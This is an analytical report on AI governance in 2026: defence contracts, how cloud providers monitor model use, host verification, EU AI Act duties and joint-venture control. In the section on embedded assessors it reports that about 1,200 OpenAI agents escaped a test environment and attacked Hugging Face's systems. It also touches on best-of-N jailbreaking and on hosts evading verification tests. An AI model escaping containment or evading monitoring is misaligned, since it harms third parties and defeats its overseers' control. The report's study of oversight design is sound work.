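That extra punishment could be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical of the harm to Anthropic's reputation and mentioned a reported valuation of over $900 billion. But in late March Lin had blocked the measures she was reviewing, so Anthropic's later growth doesn't show what they would have done to it. A smaller developer that sold mainly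 to defence contractors might have gone out of business before a court ruled.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the law's notice and response procedures, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the judges had ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

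A week later Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question important enough for all the judges, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. The September ruling stands unless the full court replaces it.

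Congress could also change the law. In July a defence bill included language that would stop the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk because it declined contract terms, according to *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment* (2026), a courtroom report on the forum LessWrong. To remove the ground on which Anthropic lost, that language would need to cover the 2018 act as well as the statute in Lin's case.

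The department hasn't softened its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, so contractors who make weapons couldn't rely on Claude. That would be a serious practical concern if accurate, but it conflicts with the rest of the evidence. RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, reported that Anthropic allows weapons development, and Lin found that the company had offered to drop everything except the two limits.

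### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published part of the contract in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give without its two exceptions. OpenAI said it had drawn the same two lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It aimed to enforce them mostly by controlling how the models run:

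- The models run only in the cloud, and not on "edge" devices, such as a computer inside a drone.
- OpenAI operates its own safeguards and can update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearance work with the department, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.
- OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it.

OpenAI expected to see far more than Anthropic could, but it got narrower promises. One sentence in the contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself, but only where a law, a regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic's limit did not depend on department policy.

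A made-up example shows when each approach works better. Suppose officials want to use a model in ten ways that both developers consider wrong. Anthropic's terms prohibit all ten, but it can't monitor use. OpenAI's terms prohibit six, and it catches and blocks half of the prohibited uses that officials attempt. If officials obey their contracts 80% of the time, Anthropic's terms prevent 8 of the ten uses, while OpenAI's approach prevents 5.4 (4.8 through obedience and 0.6 through monitoring). If officials obey only 20% of the time, the totals are 2 for Anthropic and 3.6 for OpenAI. Anthropic's approach prevents more uses as long as officials obey more than about 43% of the time, so a developer should bargain for broader prohibitions if it trusts its customer and for monitoring access if it doesn't.

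OpenAI changed the surveillance terms within days. The wording it published on 28 February barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On 2 March it announced additional language barring the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. These additions cover the earlier example of bought location records, at least when the tracking is deliberate. They don't clearly address Anthropic's worry that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

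OpenAI also said the contract would hold the department to today's surveillance and weapons laws even if they changed later. The published clauses only partly support this. They cite a specific version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, dated 25 January 2023, but identify the other laws by name or year of enactment, which doesn't normally exclude later amendments. The rest of the contract may be clearer, but OpenAI has published only excerpts.

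The excerpts also leave out what happens when the safeguards block something the department considers lawful. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards, which resembles the supplier's veto that Hegseth said he would never accept. The department may have accepted this because OpenAI adopted its standard of lawfulness, so the safeguards should stop only uses the department has already agreed to avoid. The two could still disagree about an operation, and the published terms don't specify who would settle the dispute. They also don't say whether OpenAI's cleared staff may report a breach outside the department, or even to colleagues without clearance.

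The cloud-only rule is a useful limit, but OpenAI probably relies on it too much when it says the rule prevents fully autonomous weapons. A drone that loses its radio link can't use a cloud model to decide whether to fire. But a cloud model could help draw up a list of targets hours before an attack, and a weapon with a good connection could use one during the attack. Preventing those uses depends on the contract and on OpenAI's ability to recognise them.

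Amodei was harsher in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in early March, calling the agreed safety measures "safety theater" and accusing OpenAI and the department of lying about them. He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, and the published terms include real controls that Anthropic's own arrangement lacked. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, made the more measured criticism that OpenAI relied on its own usage constraints instead of codified contractual protections. This contrast is too sharp, since the published clauses include some of those protections, though in weaker words than Anthropic wanted. After the deal, OpenAI lost a senior executive and received a protest letter from employees. Staff at OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic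 in the D.C. case.

OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and said it opposed Anthropic's designation. It also claimed that other developers, which it did not name, had reduced or removed safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. Hegseth's January order requires Google and any other company that sells AI services to the department to accept the lawful-use term or seek an exception. A company can still bargain over where its model runs, who operates the safeguards and which of its staff have clearance. The department can compare offers and pick the supplier that asks for the fewest concessions.

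## Observation of deployed systems: who can see how a model is used

The California court found that Anthropic could not see what officials typed into Claude Gov. Anthropic can see more of what ordinary businesses do with its models, but how much it sees depends on which cloud company they buy from, and the rules changed several times in 2026.

### One request through three clouds

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, sells access to Claude Fable 5.1 through its model catalogue, Bedrock, but doesn't share customers' prompts or the model's answers with Anthropic. Anthropic requires human review by AWS as a condition of access to the model. If a customer's account settings forbid storage, requests to the model fail, according to AWS's *Data retention*. If the customer allows storage and human review, AWS keeps the prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Its software searches them for signs of abuse,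 and its employees may read what the software flags. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may then email the customer with questions, and may suspend customers who break the rules or don't reply.

Anthropic's original plan gave it much more access to customer data. When Fable 5 launched in June, Bedrock customers had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). With every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had stayed with AWS. By late October, AWS was storing and reviewing the data itself. Accounts that still have the June setting work as before, but AWS advises customers to change it because it lets AWS share their data, which AWS doesn't currently do.

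AWS may not even send Anthropic summary figures from its abuse classifiers. In early June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still promised that no person would see customers' text, but it allowed AWS to compile its classifiers' metrics and share them with model developers. By early November, AWS had removed the sentence about sharing metrics. It may still share them under its contract with Anthropic, which isn't public.

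This arrangement creates an agency problem. AWS reviews text only for models whose developer insists on it, so it does this work for Anthropic's benefit but takes the complaints from its own customers. Anthropic can't see the traffic, so if AWS reported very few breaches, Anthropic couldn't tell whether customers were following the rules or reviewers were careless.

Anthropic itself operates the Claude models offered on Microsoft's Azure, and its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two ways it does so. Some models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, can run on Azure's computers. Any text that Anthropic's safety systems flag then stays on Azure for Anthropic to review, while the classifiers' scores go to Anthropic's own systems. The Fable models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure, so the loan file would leave Azure altogether. Microsoft does the reviewing for OpenAI's models, as at Duke. Its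 reviewers open flagged samples one request at a time and with a manager's approval, and for customers in the European Economic Area the reviewers are based there.

Google has two sets of rules for monitoring how customers use its models. For most models, according to its abuse monitoring page, Google uses classifiers to look for suspicious activity and may then log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default, and others can apply for an exemption. For models it calls "Advanced AI", including every version of Fable, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and its employees may read what the classifiers flag. Someone with authority to bind the customer has to accept these terms before a project can use the models.

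It is unclear whether Anthropic sees the logs that Google keeps. In late August, Google told customers that they had to let it share the logs with Anthropic. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* had said that the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers look at the logs on Google's systems, or one company may have published outdated terms. A bank's lawyers would need to know which explanation is right before approving the service.

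| Model and seller | Who runs it | What the operator keeps | Who may read flagged text | Text the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Samples that look abusive | Microsoft | None |
| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | Flagged text, up to 30 days | AWS mentions only automated checks | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on Azure's computers | Anthropic | Some text, including whatever is flagged | Anthropic | Flagged text |
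| Claude Fable on Azure | Anthropic | Everything, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Flagged text, under controlled access |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS | Everything, up to 30 days | AWS | None |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | Google | Everything, up to 30 days | Google | Unclear |

The 30-day storage rule now covers more than Fable 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic adds safeguards to Fable, particularly for cyberattacks and biology, and offers Mythos only to approved partners. Customers who can't accept this storage may use older Claude models under their existing terms.

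According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that customer verification varies by access channel, which may limit its ability to keep out malicious users. It also warned that people may get around its classifiers and monitoring or switch them off by accident. Cloud companies bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, so the channels with weaker verification make up a substantial part of its business.

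### Why developers want stored text

Anthropic argues for storage on the grounds that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In what it calls best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. An espionage campaign may spread its work over several accounts, each of which looks like a normal customer. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets. The group broke into a few of them.

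In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 1% of ordinary requests and 3% of an attacker's, so a single flag is weak evidence of an attack. If an attacker sends 100 requests from each of ten accounts, each account will get about three flags, but about 8% of innocent accounts that send 100 requests will also get three or more. If the developer can link the ten accounts, it will see about 30 flags in 1,000 requests, whereas ordinary customers would produce about ten and almost never 30.

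The developer needs only scores and account details for this count, not the prompts. That weakens the case for storing everything, and Anthropic already keeps scores without text for Claude models that run on Azure's computers. Stored text matters more when each request looks harmless on its own. An attacker could ask for a program that copies files, another that encrypts them and a third that deletes backups. Classifiers would flag none of them, but someone who read the requests together might recognise ransomware. Stored text also lets a developer search past requests for a trick it has just discovered.

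Customers have several reasons to object to a developer keeping logs of their use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports feedback from more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Most understood why logs help security. But letting another company hold their data means notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts, and rules on privileged legal files or drug-safety reports may limit who can read them. Many wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff.

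Some companies restricted their use of the models instead of waiting for new terms. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported that Microsoft's objection to the storage rule led it to limit its employees' use of Fable 5 during a legal review. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reported that Nvidia kept Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own Nemotron models for proprietary projects. It also reported that Booz Allen, a consulting firm, barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work involving proprietary software, and that Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, asked Anthropic for an irrevocable promise not to store data as a condition of offering the newest model to its customers.

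The important word in Palantir's request is "irrevocable." A company that builds products on a model wants to know that the terms will last, but Anthropic reserves the right to modify or withdraw its exemptions, including in response to misuse. Neither position is unreasonable. An irrevocable promise would protect an attacker who took over a customer's account as much as it protected the customer.

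Security specialists who spoke to Global Security Mag were divided. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, compared the complaints to early fears about cloud computing. He said companies already log email and database activity, and anyone with data too sensitive for that can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs thought developers essentially couldn't build adequate safeguards without logs. Donald McFarlane of Xcape argued that a company holding someone else's data should have duties like those of a warehouse, which must protect the goods, return them, and use them only as agreed. Running a model locally keeps the data private but removes the developer's monitoring, so strict storage rules may push some of the riskiest work to places where nobody outside the company using the model can see it.

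The storage rule probably reduced Anthropic's sales. Anthropic had predicted that the policy would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention, and that this could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt the same rule. thezvi lists Fable's data problems, weaker models and a strong competitor among the reasons the company struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. Nobody has separated the effects. Anthropic still faced pressure to give way, because customers who disliked the rule could switch to OpenAI, which continued to offer zero retention.

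### Logs that the customer keeps

Both developers responded with systems that search customers' text without letting the developer's staff read it. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic began rolling out an early version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November. The customer keeps 30 days of prompts and responses in its own cloud storage and holds the encryption keys. The cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the logs for about 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds something, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversation and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the conversation.

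Until the system is ready for them, eligible customers may use the Fable models with no storage. AWS's exemption lasts until 31 December 2026. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and usage policy still apply to these customers, but for now nobody searches their past requests for patterns.

OpenAI previewed a similar design in August. It said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would receive only the type and severity of the suspected misuse, while the customer would receive the full alert. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to show OpenAI the text. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.

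These systems work much better against some threats than others. If a thief steals a bank's password and uses Claude to attack other companies, the bank is a victim and will want to act on the alert. If the customer itself is the attacker, the alert warns the attacker, and the developer has to decide what to do with very little information to go on. Suppose 10 of its 10,000 customers are malicious, and the scan flags 90% of them and 1% of the rest. It would flag 9 attackers and about 100 honest companies. Suspending every flagged customer would cut off about 11 honest companies for each attacker, while ignoring the alerts would make collecting them pointless.

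The developer could ask flagged customers for an explanation. Honest customers would usually have an incentive to give one, but a law firm might be forbidden to show its client's file to anyone. An outside auditor with the right clearances could review such files and report only breaches to the developer, but neither company has announced such an arrangement.

### Whether the partner runs the right model

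A developer can also become a customer of its partner's service, send its own prompts, and compare the answers with those of the original model, without using any real customer's text. This reveals whether the partner has changed the model, for example by storing its weights at lower precision to save money, but not how customers use it.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested whether hosts of open-weight models were running them unaltered. Because a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, they collected several answers to each prompt from both the host and a reference copy, then measured how similar the answers were within each set and between the two sets. If the host runs the same model, its answers should resemble the reference answers as closely as the reference answers resemble each other. With about ten answers per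 prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of catching the alterations they tried.

They then tested 31 services that hosted four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. A test with a 5% false positive rate would produce only one or two false alarms among 31 services, so luck can't explain the result. The differences don't prove cheating, because a host might use different software settings or have a bug. The figure is also more than two years old, and the hosts have changed their models many times since.

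In 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, began checking the companies that host them. Its K2 Vendor Verifier focuses on tool calls, the structured instructions a model uses to run a search or another program. It sends each host the same requests and checks whether the model calls a tool when Moonshot's own service does, and whether the call is correctly formatted. Moonshot published the results for each host, which varied widely. A badly formatted call can make an agent fail halfway through a task, and users may blame Kimi, so Moonshot has a reputational reason to check hosts, separate from safety. Naming the hosts also lets customers leave those that perform poorly.

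Will Cai, Tianneng Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based only on a model's text work poorly against subtle changes to the model and hosts that try to evade detection. A host could recognise test prompts and send only those to the model it promised. One remedy the researchers considered is hardware that can prove which program it is running.

Only the developer can run the full comparison on a closed model, because outsiders have no reference copy. Anthropic could test Fable on Bedrock every day at little cost, including with prompts that the safeguards should refuse. If AWS switched off a filter by mistake, Anthropic might notice within hours. Microsoft's test in India would have been harder to catch this way, because OpenAI would have had to suspect that Bing was running GPT-4 and test it from India.

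### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives companies monitoring duties regardless of what they negotiated. If a software firm builds a credit-scoring tool on Claude and sells it to a bank in Germany, the firm is the provider of the system, the bank is its deployer, and Anthropic is the provider of the underlying general-purpose model. The Act generally treats credit scoring as high-risk.

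Under Article 26 the bank has to follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor how the tool performs. If it has reason to think the tool poses a serious risk, it has to suspend the tool and inform the provider and the authorities. It has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A bank that relied on AWS's copy of its prompts would break that rule, since AWS deletes the text after 30 days. Article 72 requires the software firm to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance, including data from deployers, for as long as the tool is in use.

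Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider. The bank would become one if it used a general chatbot to decide who gets a loan, or if it put its own name on the software firm's tool. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A usage policy that bans high-risk uses can therefore spare a developer some legal work.

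The Act assigns most of the monitoring to the company closest to the system's use, which suits faults like the misread doses at Duke. But reports go first to the system's provider, so a loan applicant's complaint might never reach Anthropic. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Because the suppliers mostly owe these to the provider, a model developer that wants reports in return has to bargain for them. Okoro and Radeljić (2026) warn in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* that customers may also struggle to get complete information from a vendor that invokes trade secrets or security.

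The Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and developers of the most capable models must also track and report serious incidents. Okoro and Radeljić write that most of the Act, including important rules on high-risk systems, began to apply on 2 August 2026. High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers generally has until 2 August 2027. The Act as passed set these dates, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, for most systems until December 2027 at the latest. If that postponement took effect, the articles described here would bind the bank and the software firm only from the later date.

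### Assessors inside the developers

Customers and regulators usually see only what a developer chooses to show them. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with employee-like access to internal systems, training and safety practices. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety procedures, report incidents as they happen and assess its models. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that Amodei compared them to the US supervisors who work on site at large banks.

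In October, without waiting for other companies, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto publication. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. When a new model arrives every few months, a delayed report could come out after customers have already moved to the next one.

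The proposal grew out of failures inside the developers. In July about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An assessor on site might have seen the warning signs or at least given an independent account afterwards. Assessors would find it much harder to examine a partner's deployment. METR's staff at Anthropic could look into how Anthropic reviews flagged text from Azure, if their access extends to those records. They couldn't read the loan file that the bank sent through Bedrock, because Anthropic doesn't have it, and their access to Anthropic doesn't entitle them to observe AWS's reviewers.

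Bank supervision offers a way to close that gap. US regulators can examine outside companies that perform certain services for a bank, such as processing its data, as if the bank did the work. A developer such as Anthropic could write a similar right into its cloud contracts. An assessor could then sample AWS's decisions on flagged text and report how often the reviewers missed a breach, without passing any customer's text to Anthropic. AWS would have to agree, and it would probably want a say in choosing the assessor because it also sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's.

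## Joint venture agreements and the decisions they can divide

As a supplier, Anthropic has only the rights over AWS that it negotiated. Joint venture partners instead write the operating company's rules, including who approves a release, who reads the logs and who can stop the service.

A developer and a hospital group might each own half of a company that sells a clinical assistant to hospitals. The developer would supply the model, and the hospital group would supply patient records, doctors to test the product and contacts with buyers.

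### Why competitors use a separate company

The partners may also compete, for instance if the developer sells a similar assistant directly to other hospitals. Sanga (2018) argues in *A Theory of Corporate Joint Ventures* that the law then gives them contradictory duties. Partnership law, which US courts generally apply to joint ventures, requires each partner to be loyal to the other. Corporate law requires each company's managers to be loyal to their own company. A sales manager at the developer who heard that a clinic wanted an assistant would have a duty both to win the clinic's business for the developer and to pass it to the venture.

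According to Sanga, companies resolve this by signing a covenant not to compete, which reserves a field for the venture, and by forming a separate company whose managers owe loyalty only to it. Boeing and Lockheed Martin set up United Launch Alliance in 2005 to launch satellites for the US government. They were suing each other at the time, after an engineer took thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents to Boeing. Their covenant defined the field by customer, cargo weight and orbit height. For seven and a half years neither could sell launches in that field, but both could use the same technology to launch commercial satellites. The separation wasn't complete, because the venture's chief executive came from Lockheed and its chief operating officer from Boeing.

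The definition of the field would also limit where an AI venture's safety rules apply. If the field were assistants for US hospitals and the hospital group blocked a new model over dose errors, the developer could still sell that model to insurers or to hospitals in Canada. The choice of law also matters, because Delaware courts enforce these covenants, while California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most of them. Sanga found it unclear how far joint ventures escape California's rule. Sanga's theory covers who owns a business opportunity, but not who should stop a dangerous product.

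### Board seats and directors' duties

Each parent usually appoints directors to the venture's board, either a fixed number or a number based on its shareholding, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Who owns the joint venture company?* explains. A smaller owner may get only an observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote. The agreement sets a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. If the quorum must include a particular partner, that partner can block a decision by staying away. That would be dangerous if the venture needed a board meeting to switch off a faulty model.

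Small differences in shareholding can matter a great deal. *Ownership and Control in Joint Ventures* notes that ownership stakes cluster at 50% and at 50% plus one share. But partners with equal stakes can have unequal votes. *Who's in Charge?* (2020), by Ankura, a consultancy that advises on joint ventures, describes Raízen, a fuel business that Shell and the Brazilian company Cosan formed in 2010. They own its companies equally, but Shell has 51% of the votes in the one that refines and sells fuel, and Cosan has 51% in the one that makes biofuels. Likewise, a developer could have the deciding vote on model versions, and the hospital group on which staff may use them.

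Joint venture directors who work for one parent company can face a conflict. In the UK, they must promote the success of the venture for the benefit of all its owners. Suppose a release would be profitable for the venture, but the developer would lose more than the venture gained because the release would damage trust in the developer elsewhere. If there were no other reason to refuse the release, the director who works for the developer would have a duty to approve it, even though the developer would want it refused.

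*JV Directors Duty of Loyalty* (McGovern, Branding and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 50 joint venture agreements and found that 52% didn't mention directors' duty of loyalty, which usually leaves the default law in force, and 34% waived it completely. Complete waivers appeared in 57% of the US ventures and in none elsewhere. Many US ventures are limited liability companies (LLCs), and the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* lets an LLC's owners remove directors' duties by agreement, except the basic duty of good faith and fair dealing.

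Shareholders are generally free to vote in their own interest. McGovern and colleagues therefore suggest moving some contentious decisions from the board to the shareholders, although they warn that this can weaken the board. A developer that expects to refuse some profitable releases should have the right to refuse them as a shareholder. But the hospital group would also be free to vote for its own profit. Directors owe their duty to the company, so patients can't rely on that duty either.

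### Reserved matters, information and the licence

Reserved matters usually include changes to the company's constitution, large contracts and the appointment of senior staff. Partners can add safety decisions. Clifford Chance's *Doing Business in the Middle East* (2026) advises AI ventures to define carefully which decisions managers can take without the owners, because technology and regulation can change within weeks. If the hospital group had to approve every update, the developer couldn't fix a flaw quickly. If it had to approve only "major" updates, the partners could disagree about which updates were major, much as people can disagree about whether Microsoft's small test in India needed the joint safety board's review. Partners can avoid most of that argument by naming events that both sides can check, such as a new set of model weights or the removal of a filter.

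*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws a similar lesson from nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls. Vetoes in those fields apply at points where control is still possible. For example, non-proliferation rules restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry. For an AI venture, the equivalent point comes before the developer hands over the weights or turns on the service.

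A partner also needs information to use its veto well. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC's owner can demand full information about the business for a purpose related to its stake, and can go to court if the company refuses or takes more than five business days to reply. But the manager may withhold trade secrets and anything the company has promised a third party to keep confidential. If the hospital group managed the venture, it could cite customers' confidentiality clauses to refuse a request for logs. The partners can expand these rights in their agreement, for example by requiring that both receive test results, incident reports and counts of flagged prompts. Partners that compete with each other have to be careful about what else they share. Foley & Lardner's *Private Equity’s AI Bet* notes that antitrust regulators are paying more attention to information-sharing rights and overlapping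 board seats in AI investments.

Clifford Chance recommends training the partner that didn't supply the technology, so that it can take part in decisions on equal terms. If a hospital group's directors couldn't interpret a safety evaluation, the developer's engineers would in practice decide on a release, even though the group had formal authority over it.

The licence determines whether the venture can use the model. Boeing and Lockheed gave United Launch Alliance a perpetual, irrevocable and free licence to their rocket technology, without sharing it with each other. Sanga thinks access to the technology was probably worth more than the venture itself. An equally generous AI licence would prevent the developer from threatening to withdraw the model to get better terms from the hospital group, but it would also prevent the developer from withdrawing a model after discovering a danger. The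 partners could compromise on a licence that the developer can't end for commercial reasons but can suspend for a hazard listed in the agreement.

### Deadlock and exit

Ankura examined 30 joint venture agreements between equal owners and found that most had only standard terms for deadlock. In 80%, a dispute goes to more senior executives. If they can't settle it, 57% of the agreements provide for binding arbitration and 17% for non-binding mediation. Only 27% let a partner leave or close the venture if the deadlock persists. *The Board Can Make or Break a Joint Venture* (Gore-Randall and Daniel, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy BCG in which up to a third of failed ventures owed some of their problems to boards without clear decision rights and disciplined processes. Both consultancies sell governance advice, so they have a reason to exaggerate the problem, but this doesn't cast doubt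 on Ankura's count of clauses.

In 30% of Ankura's sample, last year's budget carries over until the partners agree on a new one. An AI venture could similarly keep the last approved model in service, although that would be a poor outcome if the new version fixed a dangerous flaw. One aerospace venture let an independent director decide only whether a business opportunity fell within the venture's scope. An AI venture could ask such a director to decide only whether a model had passed a test that both partners had agreed on.

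Other contract terms work well for investments but badly for safety. A sole-risk clause lets one partner pursue a project alone and bear its costs. If it covered releases, the hospital group could launch a model that the developer had refused to approve. The developer wouldn't bear the costs, but patients could still receive a wrong dose.

Under a Russian roulette clause, described in Mondaq's *Joint Ventures in the Clean Energy Sector*, one partner names a price and the other must either buy or sell at that price. A partner that can't afford to buy may have to accept a low offer. Ankura's *Future-Proofing JVs* describes a US company that was clearly going to be the seller under such a clause. Its partner could safely offer 10 to 15% less than the business was worth, which cost the company between $120 million and $180 million. A disagreement over safety shouldn't trigger such a clause, because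 the richer partner could buy out the more cautious one and then release the model.

A veto also ends when its holder leaves the venture. The median joint venture lasts ten years, and most end when one partner buys out the others, according to Ankura's *At-Will Exit in JV Agreements*. The cautious partner's limits survive a buy-out only if the licence or the sale contract repeats them. Partners can also agree in advance on what will justify leaving. The median agreement has seven such triggers, Ankura found, and about 9% include one based on performance. Goodyear and Sumitomo agreed that either could start an exit if their venture failed to win 6% of Japan's tyre market. An AI venture could similarly make repeated failures on a safety test a trigger.

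Courts offer a slower way out, but a partner worried about a dangerous model needs a remedy that works within hours. Delaware lets either owner of an equally owned joint venture corporation ask a court to dissolve it if the two can't agree on whether to continue. If they don't agree on a plan within three months, the court may appoint a receiver, as Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Grants Dissolution of 50/50 Joint Venture* (2018) explains. In August 2025, however, the court refused to dissolve two ventures because "the petitioners have more work to do", according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Explains Nuances of § 273 Dissolution Requirements* (2025).

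### Dividing five AI decisions

The developer and the hospital group could combine these devices in the following way:

| Decision | Who proposes | Who may block | What happens on deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release of a model | Developer, with test results | Hospital group | No release until both agree. Any earlier approved version stays in service |
| New user group, such as nurses | Hospital group | Developer, if no test covers the group's tasks | Existing users keep access, and an independent director decides within 30 days |
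| Change of safeguards | Either | Either, if the change loosens a safeguard | The stricter setting stays. A tighter one lapses after 30 days unless both accept it |
| Access to logs | Developer | Hospital group, for text that identifies patients | An outside auditor reads the text and reports only breaches |
| Emergency suspension | Either | Nobody, for the first day | An independent director decides whether the service restarts |

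The 30-day limit on tighter safeguards exists because a filter can also do harm, for instance by refusing a doctor's urgent question about an overdose.

Two agreements can give partners the same vetoes and still produce very different results, depending on what happens when nobody uses them. A rule of "no release until agreed" favours caution, while "release unless blocked" favours speed. If the hospital group's reviewers finish on time for only seven releases in ten, the other three wait under the first rule and go live without a completed review under the second. Each rule also gives one partner a reason to stall. A cautious partner can delay its answer indefinitely under the first, and a hasty partner can send the test results late under the second. Starting the review deadline only when the reviewers have all the evidence limits both tactics.

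The early-release example gives a rough rule for choosing the default. Waiting for tests gained 7 if an early release was very harmful and lost 1 if it was much less harmful. Partners who can't tell which case they face should wait if the chance of the more harmful one is above one in eight. The chance may well be that high for a new model, but it wouldn't be for a corrected spelling mistake in the menu, so one agreement can use both defaults.

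### Who can stop the service

Suppose each partner checks the service for danger every week. Each has a 0.6 probability of spotting a real hazard and a 0.1 probability of raising a false alarm when there is none. The partners judge independently.

| Rule | Real hazards that stop the service | False alarms that stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| Either partner may suspend | 1 − 0.4² = 84% | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
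| One named partner decides | 60% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 0.6² = 36% | 0.1² = 1% |

If one week in 100 brings a real hazard, letting either partner suspend alone causes about 19 needless stops in the other 99 weeks, compared with about one if both must agree. But it also raises the chance of stopping the hazard from 36% to 84%. Letting either partner suspend is therefore better if missing the hazard would do more than about 37 times as much harm as a needless stop. Giving the decision to one named partner is never the best choice with these numbers, because its results fall exactly halfway between those of the other two rules.

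Shorter stops make the cautious rule much less disruptive. If the independent director could identify every false alarm within a day, so that needless stops lasted a day instead of a week, the 37 would fall to about 5. This is why the table gives each partner an unconditional right to suspend for only one day.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on its independence from the first. If both partners used the same test and always reached the same conclusion, either rule would stop 60% of hazards and 10% of false alarms. The developer should therefore examine the model while the hospital group examines how staff use it, as Duke's clinicians did when they found the dose errors.

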